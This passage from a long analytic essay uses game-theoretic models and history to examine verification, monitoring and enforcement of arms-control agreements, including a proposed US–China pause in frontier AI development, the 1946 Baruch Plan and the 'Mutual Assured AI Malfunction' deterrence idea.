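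Sagan's second reason is shirking. In his illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise work independently, two of them stop 84 per cent of attacks, four stop 76 per cent and six stop none. Bunn finds this collapse implausible because many facilities employ large forces. If each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, the share of attacks stopped peaks at about 92 per cent, with five guards. If the reduction is only 5 per cent, seven guards stop 99.6 per cent. No published data could show which of these assumptions was right.

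Guards who care about the outcome may still shirk. Suppose a guard loses 1 by checking an alarm, and every guard loses 10 if nobody checks. A lone guard always checks. With two guards, there is a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which each ignores the alarm 10 per cent of the time, so both ignore it 1 per cent of the time. With four guards, each ignores it 46 per cent of the time and all four ignore it 4.6 per cent of the time. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) also shows formally that free riding can make a system with more backups less reliable. In the alarm example, an easy remedy is to make one named guard responsible for each alarm, which restores the reliability of a lone guard.

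The last of Sagan's reasons is overcompensation, in which people take more risk because they trust an added safeguard. The booster joint that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 had two rubber O-rings, the second meant to seal if the first leaked. In the account that Farnam Street reproduces, managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their objections to launching in the cold after an official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold had stiffened both. Others have explained the decision by pressure to launch or by NASA's habit of accepting familiar risks, so the case doesn't prove Sagan's point, but the mechanism is plausible for a laboratory too. If a new safeguard halves the chance that an accident escapes and the laboratory then doubles its dangerous work, the risk is unchanged, and if the new safeguard shares a flaw with the old one, the risk is higher than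 before.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms: insider threats, shirking and overcompensation. With insider threats alone, security rose and then fell as the guard force grew, because he held the capacity to supervise guards constant. The simulated officials reacted to the fall by hiring more guards. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation didn't reverse the gains by itself, but it left the system vulnerable to a shared failure. The simulation is built on Sagan's assumptions, so it can't confirm them, and Ghaffarzadegan cites critics who think Sagan exaggerated the dangers of redundancy.

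Real attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to show how the size of a guard force affects its performance. Bunn proposes measuring this with the mock attacks that American facilities already stage, using equipment similar to laser tag. The guards know when a test is under way, which probably hides some of the shirking. He would have independent teams design the exercises, because guard forces are unlikely to look hard for their own shirking.

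## Verification agreements between rival states

A rich state can pay for better controls in another country only if the government there admits its inspectors. Rival states often refuse inspection even when, as in the prisoners' dilemma, both would prefer that neither had the weapon. The usual explanation is that each expects the other to cheat in secret.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect its bases. They argue that states resist inspections because inspectors who can confirm that a base has no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it.

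### When proof of restraint exposes weakness

In their model, state A watches state B, which may arm. In each period B can pay *k* for an attempt that succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. By avoiding war or an arms race, the two states save a surplus *S*, which A can offer B as a reward for restraint. B complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ(*N* − *P*) − *k*/δ

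where *N* is what B could get once armed, *P* is what it gets after A catches it, and δ is the weight on the next period's payoffs relative to this period's. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, and also if the attempt fails and A detects it. The right-hand side is what B expects to gain by trying.

Suppose, for illustration, that everything the two states dispute is worth 100 and δ is 0.99. In a conflict today, A would get 55 and B 35, so conflict destroys 10. Once armed, B would get 70. An attempt to arm costs B 1 and succeeds one time in five. The condition becomes (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 10 ≥ 0.2 × 35 − 1.01, so A must detect about 50 per cent of failed attempts. If A can do that with spies and satellites, the two states can reach a deal without inspectors.

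If spies and satellites detect only 30 per cent of failed attempts, a deal requires B to admit inspectors. It must also give each state at least as much as that state could get by breaking it. B could expel the inspectors and start arming, which would be worth 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 35 − 1.01, or about 41. A could use what the inspectors had learned to fight B on better terms than before. Since the two states have only 100 to share, A's payoff from conflict after inspection can't exceed 59. Suppose inspections raise that payoff from 55 to 58 and lower B's from 35 to 32. A deal is then possible if inspections detect at least 57 per cent of failed attempts. If inspections raise A's payoff to 62, no deal is possible at any level of detection, because the two states would together need 103.

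Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections reveal nothing except whether B is arming, a deal is always possible, however fast B could arm and however slowly A would respond. With perfect inspection, A would learn of any violation at once and be no worse off than without a deal. In an online appendix, they let both states arm and inspect each other. The results are similar, but a deal is impossible if either state has too much to hide.

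How much inspectors have to see depends on the technology and on what the agreement bans. To enforce a ban on producing fissile material, they need to visit a few large plants. If the agreement instead allowed states to produce the material but not to make weapons from it, inspectors would need access to many military bases, where weapons work is quick and looks like ordinary explosives testing. A technology like the imaginary kiln would be even harder to inspect, since any workshop could hold one, including workshops inside arms factories. States may therefore be least willing to accept inspection of the technologies that most need it.

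### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman call arms control exceedingly rare in history, citing military spending rather than a count of agreements. They note that arming took about 2.2 per cent of world output in 2016, and that three periods of rivalry account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the offices of the security service that concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials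 took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were built in the open, so spies could report a violation long before it mattered, and the naval treaties did without inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

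In the Cold War, satellites let each superpower count the other's missile silos, which made the SALT I limits possible without inspectors. The missiles covered by the later Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty were small and mobile, so satellites weren't enough. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled on a narrower arrangement, in which a sensor at one missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

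These cases support the argument well, but they can't show how often the same problem prevents agreement elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves and judged how dangerous inspections seemed from the same negotiations whose outcomes they wanted to explain. Other scholars blame domestic politics for failed negotiations, but Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous to accept. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) lists proving compliance without inviting espionage among the technical challenges that any new agreement still faces.

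### How much monitoring rivals will pay for

Coe and Vaynman leave out the cost of running inspections, which they consider negligible next to the cost of arming. The economist Li Gan makes the opposite simplification, assuming that inspections are expensive but reveal no secrets. His preprint *Agreements Have a Clock*, dated November 2026, studies a pause in the development of the most capable AI systems. He wrote it partly to test Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040.

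One country leads the other by six months. During the pause, both stop making their systems more capable but continue safety research. Each values its own survival at 1 and control over the technology at 4, and they divide control equally unless one of them breaks out. Developing the technology reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and waiting reduces it by 0.2. The risk of a catastrophe, which would destroy everything either country values, rises with the number of countries that advance.

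| What a country and its rival do | Chance of catastrophe | The country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances while the rival pauses | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both advance | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and get 1.0.

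Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* per month while a violation is going on. If the other country has *w* months in which a response would still help, the chance of catching a violation in time is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. A violator caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one who escapes gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good if

3.2e⁻ᵐʷ + 1.0(1 − e⁻ᵐʷ) ≤ 2.5

which means that e⁻ᵐʷ can be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter. At the start of the pause the response window is 12 months, so monitoring has to produce 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

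Each country must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. Monitoring at a rate of *m* findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Before that reduction, the pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible only while the rate needed for deterrence is below this limit. The two are equal when the response window is 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, at least one country would rather race than accept the monitoring needed for deterrence.

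Detection deters only if the other country would act on it. Gan shows that this country does better to restart development if the control it would recover, weighted by its chance of surviving the race, exceeds the sum of the extra cost and the extra risk to its survival. In the example, the country recovers 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and gives up 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so its threat to restart is credible.

A more dangerous race makes the threat to restart it less credible. With the other numbers unchanged, a country would rather keep waiting than race once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeded about 53 per cent. In the AI scenario behind Gan's model, that chance is 80 per cent. When he uses that scenario's risks in the game, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout at first. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. For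 a technology that could end civilisation, an agreement that relies on the threat of a race may therefore fail because countries would be too afraid to carry it out.

Governments may also fail to respond even when responding would benefit them. NIPP (2026), a think tank paper, claims that Washington usually avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process. This is an argument by opponents of arms control treaties rather than a measurement, but the effect could be large. By Gan's numbers, if a government responded to only half of its findings, monitoring would need a 64 per cent chance of catching a violation in time. At the start of the pause, that level of monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by about 2.3, well above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

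### The shrinking response window

In Gan's baseline, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Initially, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer ideas spread as the gap closes. The rest comes from its own research, which depends on computing power. A pause doesn't stop either country from building data centres, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme therefore covers the same distance in less time if it begins later in the pause.

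| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would cost so much that both countries would do better in a race, where the payoff is 1.0. The gap between the two countries' systems stays the same throughout, so an inspector who checked only that gap would not detect any change.

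A fixed standard for inspectors fails for the same reason. Requiring them to find any violation within a year looks adequate when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But if the follower begins a secret programme in month 12, it overtakes the leader 8.61 months later. Inspectors who find the programme after ten months have met the standard, even though the follower is already ahead.

How long an agreement can last depends heavily on the price of monitoring. At half the price, cooperation remains possible until month 31.8. Even then, a 36-month pause doesn't break down, because the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed and the game no longer applies. At double the price, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day, so no agreement can start. Slow responses also shorten the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart,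 cooperation remains possible only until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and if it needs two, until month 10.9.

Gan suggests that the countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and verify it. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both, so they are less tempted to cheat and willing to spend more on monitoring. In his example, cooperation then remains possible until month 25.5, whereas Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months.

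Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at the baseline price. If the two countries were equally capable, any secret advance would put the violator ahead immediately, and the outcome would depend on how large a decisive lead had to be. No agreement would be possible if a six-month lead were enough, but one could last until month 12.4 if the lead had to be 12 months.

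The interwar naval treaties could rely on spies alone because shipyards could not hide a battleship or finish one quickly, so the response window stayed long enough. By contrast, a treaty on a technology whose inputs keep getting cheaper lacks this protection unless it also limits the inputs. Gan doesn't model a limit on computing power inside the agreement, but his table implies that stopping its growth would keep the window at 12 months.

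### Deterred breakouts and successful ones

A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs its payoffs as Gan assumes. Some governments might still attempt a breakout, because they misjudge the odds, value control at more than 4, or are led by someone who doesn't care about the consequences. They would have a 68 per cent chance of escaping detection until it was too late. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one country attempts a breakout whatever the monitoring, the chance of a successful breakout is about 3.4 per cent, even though the agreement deters every government that makes the calculation.

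To limit the chance of escape to β, monitoring has to produce ln(1/β)/*w* findings a month. Under Sotos's inputs, a regime would have to stop 99.6 per cent of attempts. Catching that share takes 0.46 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than 14 times the rate needed for deterrence, and would cost each country 12.4 to protect a gain of 1.5. The most monitoring that both countries would voluntarily pay for on the first day catches 49 per cent of attempts. Rivals who sign an agreement because it benefits them will therefore not pay for controls as effective as a catastrophic technology may require, unless monitoring becomes far cheaper or they come to value survival much more highly.

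In this model, a breakout succeeds if the follower passes the leader's frozen position before the leader responds. That is not itself a catastrophe. In Gan's baseline, a leader that waited out the full 36 months after such a breakout would still reach the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to coerce its rival.

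### What the agreement game leaves out

Gan says that he has no evidence for the values he assigns to survival and control, and that the other payoffs and the monitoring cost are also illustrative. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The result least dependent on these choices is that the window keeps shrinking as long as computing power grows and neither country adapts. If a shorter window requires more monitoring and there is a limit to what the countries will spend on it, cooperation must eventually fail unless something else changes.

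The largest omission from Gan's model is the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections may reveal other secrets. If losing those secrets harmed each country as much as paying for the inspections, the effect in the model would be the same as doubling the cost of inspections, and no agreement could start. The true effect could be worse, because a rival may gain from the secrets and then have more reason to break the agreement. Gan's result also qualifies Coe and Vaynman's claim that a deal is always possible if inspections reveal no other secrets. They assume that monitoring costs nothing, but when a response window is short, monitoring good enough to deter may cost more than the deal is worth.

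In the game, every inspection finding is true. A real inspectorate would sometimes accuse an innocent country, and the other country might restart in response. If the chance of this were 1 per cent a month, false alarms would turn about 30 per cent of three-year pauses into races. Gan also considers only one round of decisions at a time. Countries that expected to renew an agreement many times might have more reason to honour it, so his results may be too pessimistic.

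Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries have signed and paid for monitoring. If a country expects its rival to advance, it can get 1.0 by advancing too. Pausing would bring only 0.6, or the same 1.0 if monitoring detects the rival's advance in time. Monitoring makes cooperation possible without giving either country a reason to expect it, so the outcome could depend on what the two governments believe about each other at the start.

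### Races without an agreement

Economists have also asked whether rivals might restrain themselves without a treaty. Many models of technology races give the players a single decision about how much safety to sacrifice for speed. In one such model, as Gan describes it, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) solve for the level of safety that countries choose when they have different information about each other's capabilities. They examine how this uncertainty, and how decisive winning is, affect the risk of disaster. In Gan's model, the countries know each other's capabilities when the pause begins but may fail to see a later change.

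In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. While either is still advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to rival states. They first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Neither firm then continues past the point where the hazard rate of the disaster equals the proportional gain in profit from advancing further against a rival that has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

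This kind of restraint can come very late. In one example, which uses parameters from the paper's plots, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 per unit of time and the firms may continue until it reaches 0.8. The chance that disaster strikes before they stop is 78 per cent in that case, and at least 44 per cent in every equilibrium. Full transparency can therefore end a race without making it safe, although these numbers are only illustrative.

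A firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival notices. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, both firms may therefore race forever, which makes disaster certain. A treaty between rival states would have to give each side a way to prove that it has stopped, as the firms here need, and monitoring that reveals secret advances, as in Gan's model.

Faster detection doesn't always help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may never stop, whatever the danger. If this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Somewhat faster detection can then destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, because each loses little by waiting to confirm that the other has stopped. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

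In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow firms to pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, and disaster can occur only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. The firms can therefore *pace* themselves by advancing no faster than safety does. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms advance at full speed, safety advances at half that speed, and the hazard rate is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. Both firms then prefer pacing to racing if the hazard rate exceeds (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5 per cent a year.

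When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria. When the hazard is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but unrestrained racing is not. Faster progress on safety favours pacing, but the racing equilibrium persists even when safety research almost keeps up with the firms' top speed. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them, because a cheat can then build a larger lead before the other firm can respond.

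Greater danger therefore encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in Gan's it can make an agreement impossible by removing the threat to restart. The models differ in what happens after a violation. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down at any time, and a firm that pulls ahead still has reason to fear causing a disaster. Gan's violator is committed to its programme until the end, and in his baseline it accepts a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe in return for sole control. The effect of danger on an agreement thus depends partly on whether a government that has begun to cheat could still stop and would be frightened enough to do so.

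## Enforcement: who acts on a violation

Detection deters violations only if someone will act on it. In Gan's model, only the violator's one rival can do so. But when a violation threatens many states, each can hope that another will deal with it.

### Who pays for punishment

Suppose ten states have banned a weapon and one of them starts to build it. An embargo would make it stop, which is worth 2 to each of the other nine, or 18 in all. The embargo costs 5 in lost trade, and no state will bear that whole cost alone to gain 2. The nine could split the cost and gain about 1.4 each, but a state that keeps trading while the other eight impose the embargo gains the full 2. Such a state is a *second-order free-rider*, because it obeys the ban but leaves the punishing to others. If all nine do this, nobody imposes the embargo.

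If the weapon is catastrophic, so that each of the nine would lose 1,000 once it was finished, any of them would rather lose the 5 by acting alone than let that happen. But like the guards who hear an alarm, each hopes that another will act. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, all nine fail to act only about 0.3 per cent of the time. If they think the inspectors have only a one-in-twenty chance of being right, each expects to lose 50 instead of 1,000, and all nine fail to act 7.5 per cent of the time. Weak evidence therefore makes free-riding much worse, even when the violation is real.

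### Individual punishers and a standing fund

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared two ways of paying for punishment. In *peer punishment*, individuals fine free-riders after the joint project, at their own expense. In *pool punishment*, people pay into a fund before the project begins, much as taxpayers support a police force, so they pay even if nobody cheats.

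The main example uses groups of five. A contributor pays 1, which the game triples and divides among the other four members. Each member gets 2 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does. Anyone who stays out of the project gets 1. A peer-punisher contributes and then pays 0.7 for each free-rider in the group, which costs that free-rider 0.7. A pool-punisher contributes and also pays 0.7 into the fund, which fines each free-rider 0.7 for every pool-punisher in the group.

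In a group of four pool-punishers, a fifth person contributes to the project but not to the punishment fund. She gets 2 and they each get 1.3, so others copy her and the fund runs out of money. If the fund also fines people who don't pay into it, she loses 2.8 and ends up with −0.8. Peer-punishers can't easily punish people who don't punish, because while everyone contributes to the project, nobody has a reason to punish, and someone who never would looks the same as someone who would.

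In the model, people tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try another strategy at random. Sigmund and colleagues solved the case where copying is strict and experiments are very rare. A fund that fines only free-riders prevails one-seventh of the time. If it also fines people who don't pay into it, it takes over permanently. Peer-punishers prevail 94 per cent of the time in a population of 92, whether or not they also punish non-punishers. When the two systems compete, the fund wins if it fines non-payers; otherwise, peer punishment usually wins.

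Everyone in the lasting regime gets 1.3 instead of 2, because they all pay into a punishment fund even when there is nobody left to fine. Peer punishment avoids this loss once everyone contributes, but people who never punish can gradually replace those who do. Free-riders then spread, and cooperation collapses and has to start again. A village that shares a pasture can survive such a collapse, but a regime guarding against the end of civilisation might not, so for such a regime stability is probably worth the loss of 0.7.

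Both systems take hold only if people can opt out of the project. A lone pool-punisher among four free-riders gets −1.7, while each of them gets 0.05, so nobody copies him. If free-riders can leave for a safe payoff of 1, they do, and a few contributors can then start afresh. Nobody can opt out of the risk that someone else's weapon destroys the planet, and in the model's compulsory version, free-riders take over in the long run. The model therefore gives no reason to expect states to arrive at a punishment fund by trial and error, though governments, unlike Sigmund's players, can plan ahead.

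### Treaties that enforce themselves

A further difficulty with a fund for punishing states is that no higher authority can make states pay into it. The economist Scott Barrett (1994) therefore required environmental treaties to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member can gain by leaving, no outsider can gain by joining, and members must want to carry out any punishment when the time comes.

Suppose each state's restraint costs it 5 and brings 2 to each of ten states, including itself. A treaty with three members gives each of them 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. If one leaves, restraint no longer pays for the other two, so they stop as well and the leaver gets 0. Each member therefore stays. A treaty with four members gives each of them 3, but a member that leaves gets 6, because the other three still gain by continuing and won't carry out a threat to stop. The treaty therefore settles at three members,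 with a total gain of 45 across the ten states, while restraint by all ten would bring 150. Barrett found more generally that a self-enforcing treaty often achieves little where cooperation would bring the most.

Members can improve on this with a punishment that does them almost no harm. In the example, a state that leaves a ten-member treaty gains 3, so the threat of losing trade worth 4 would keep it in. Barrett gives trade restrictions much of the credit for the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members agreed not to trade the banned chemicals with countries outside it.

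A ban on a catastrophic weapon may be easier to sustain, since a single breach could ruin everyone. If a breach would lower every state's payoff by 20, including the violator's, no state would breach the ban to gain 5 while all the others complied. The ban then fails only if some state values the weapon at more than 20 or expects another to breach first. Both were true of the great powers when they first tried to ban the atomic bomb.

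### The plans of 1946

In early 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, spent about seven weeks studying how to control them. They concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspection alone would fail. Much of the work needed for a bomb is also needed for a power station, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. A single enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, and capable people wouldn't want such dreary work.

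Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. Countries could still do most research and run safer reactors under licence. Inspectors would have a much simpler task, because any mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would itself be a violation. Inspections would therefore be less likely to miss a violation or to accuse an innocent country. They noted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. The Authority would have been of little use against Bostrom's bomb made of glass and metal.

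A country could still seize the plants on its own soil, but this would be an open act, and its rivals would have plants too. The Authority was to spread its plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" between nations. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the consultants hoped this would reassure countries afraid of being left exposed if the Authority collapsed. The consultants' report, usually called the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, based the plan's security on preventing surprise attack. It left other nations to respond, "alone or in concert".

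Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, demanded penalties that were as immediate and certain as possible in his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). They would apply to offences such as holding a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. A Carnegie Endowment (2005) history says that this automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto a penalty, because there would be little time for debate. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

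The veto became the main public dispute. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction would have been a threat of war. With or without a veto, enforcement would have depended on whether any government was willing to fight the Soviet Union. A proposal described in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* came close to this view. It banned the veto, but added that a grave violation might also give other states the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, which they can use without a vote.

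The order of the steps divided the two sides at least as deeply. The Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process early without losing much. The survey would also have exposed Soviet secrets, the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb at once and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would set the penalties in its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

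Ten of the commission's 12 members voted for Baruch's proposals in December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. By early 1947 the plan was a dead letter, according to the official American history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined". Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If so, no voting rule could have saved the plan. The episode also provides little evidence about whether the Authority would have worked, since nobody ever set it up.

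### Enforcement by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe enforcement by rival states, without a court or a vote. A state that sought sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and the fear of sabotage would deter states from starting one. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The responses escalate from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

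MAIM largely avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because it needs only one frightened rival to act, and that rival acts to protect itself. Its threat of sabotage may also be more credible than the threat in Gan's model, because a country can carry it out without entering a race it fears. In his example, a country gets 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances and 2.5 if both pause. If sabotage restores the pause 70 per cent of the time, it is worth up to 0.7 × (2.5 − 0.6) = 1.33 to that country.

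Whether sabotage deters depends on how often it would succeed and how much it would hurt the project's owner. Suppose a project would bring its owner 10 if completed and cost it 5 if rivals disabled it. The owner holds back only if the chance of the project being disabled is above two-thirds. To disable it, rivals must notice it in time, decide to act and carry out the sabotage successfully. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, they stop 73 per cent of projects, which is just enough to deter the owner. At 80 per cent per step they stop 51 per cent, which is too few. If sabotage only caused a delay that cost the owner 1, rivals would have to successfully sabotage about 91 per cent of projects.

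Rivals therefore have to be able to see the project. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes that they can. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to reveal a lot, and they think the threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections. AI systems could carry out these inspections on site and report only whether a project complied. This would answer Coe and Vaynman's worry about leaked secrets, but Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative.

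States also need to agree on which projects would provoke an attack. A data centre that serves ordinary customers may look much like one that is training a dangerous system. Under MAIM, a state would have to act on an estimate of what an unfinished project might become, whereas in nuclear deterrence it retaliates against an attack that everyone can see. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear comparison soon after the paper appeared.

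The facilities must remain vulnerable to attack too. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. The researchers would still like states to agree not to fortify data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. If developers learned to train such systems with far less computing power, there might be no large facility to attack.

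Finally, an attack must not grow into a war. The paper recommends building data centres far from cities and developing cyberattacks so that states don't have to use missiles. It also notes that some cyberattacks leave few signs and could pass for the ordinary failures of a training run. Hiding an attack in this way limits escalation but weakens deterrence, because a government that blames faulty equipment doesn't know that anyone has punished it. Such attacks are more like Kaplan's undercover agents, who stop plots without deterring anyone from starting them.

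The historical record on whether states would act is not encouraging. The paper mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A rival on the verge of superintelligence might frighten a government more than China's bomb did, but attacking a nuclear power would also be riskier than attacking China would have been before it had the bomb.

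The case for MAIM is partly a comparison with the alternatives, as the title of Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), suggests. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a voluntary pause without verification would be ineffective and that an open bid for monopoly would provoke sabotage anyway. It also presents the standoff as temporary, a period in which states would have reason to build better verification. This is a reasonable defence if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but it doesn't show that the standoff would last long enough for states to build anything better.

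### One enforcer, a club or every state for itself

The 1946 plans and MAIM give the decision to punish to different parties. To see how much this matters, suppose five powers watch a sixth country. Each independently decides to act on a real violation 80 per cent of the time, and each mistakes an innocent project for a violation 5 per cent of the time. For comparison, suppose a single world enforcer has the same two rates.

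| Who can order a response | Response to a real violation | Attack on an innocent project | Speed of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single world enforcer | 80% | 5% | That of the enforcer |
| A club in which all five must agree | 33% | Under 0.0001% | That of the slowest member |
| A club in which three of five must agree | 94% | 0.1% | That of the third-fastest member |
| Any one of the five | 99.97% | 23% | That of the fastest power |

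A regime that has to stop 99.6 per cent of attempts, as under Sotos's inputs, can't rely on majority voting, which responds to 94 per cent of them. Only decentralised retaliation responds often enough, but it also leads to attacks on almost a quarter of innocent projects. This is the unilateralist's curse again, since the most alarmed power decides for everyone. Majority voting looks like the best compromise, but the table overstates its accuracy, because allies often share intelligence and their mistakes would tend to coincide. If the violator is one of the five powers, the majority's response rate falls to 82 per cent, and a unanimity rule never produces a response, which was Baruch's complaint about the veto.

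The 80 per cent figure also depends on the powers being willing to act. A world enforcer stronger than any violator would have little to fear from retaliation. Members of a club can share the risk and pay for a standing force in advance, as Sigmund's pool-punishers do, so that nobody saves money by refusing to take part later. Decentralised retaliation is least credible when the violator is much stronger than its rivals, since a weak state that attacks a strong one may suffer more harm than it prevents.

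A single enforcer concentrates the most power. Caplan thought lasting totalitarianism far more likely under one world government than among many independent countries. A world enforcer need not govern everything, but no state could stop it from doing so. Members of a club can restrain one another, but they can also unite against outsiders. Decentralised retaliation leaves power where it already is, but lets every strong state attack on its own suspicion. Even a fund like Sigmund's can be abused, because if it can fine everyone who fails to pay, it can also fine people who have done nothing wrong. Sigmund and colleagues do not model who would keep the enforcers in check.

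## Keeping the controllers from abusing their power

The Roman poet Juvenal advised against setting guards over an unfaithful wife because nobody could trust the guards. A control regime has the same problem. If inspectors can take bribes or blackmail the people they inspect, they need supervisors, who need supervisors of their own, and the chain has no obvious end.

### Guards who watch one another

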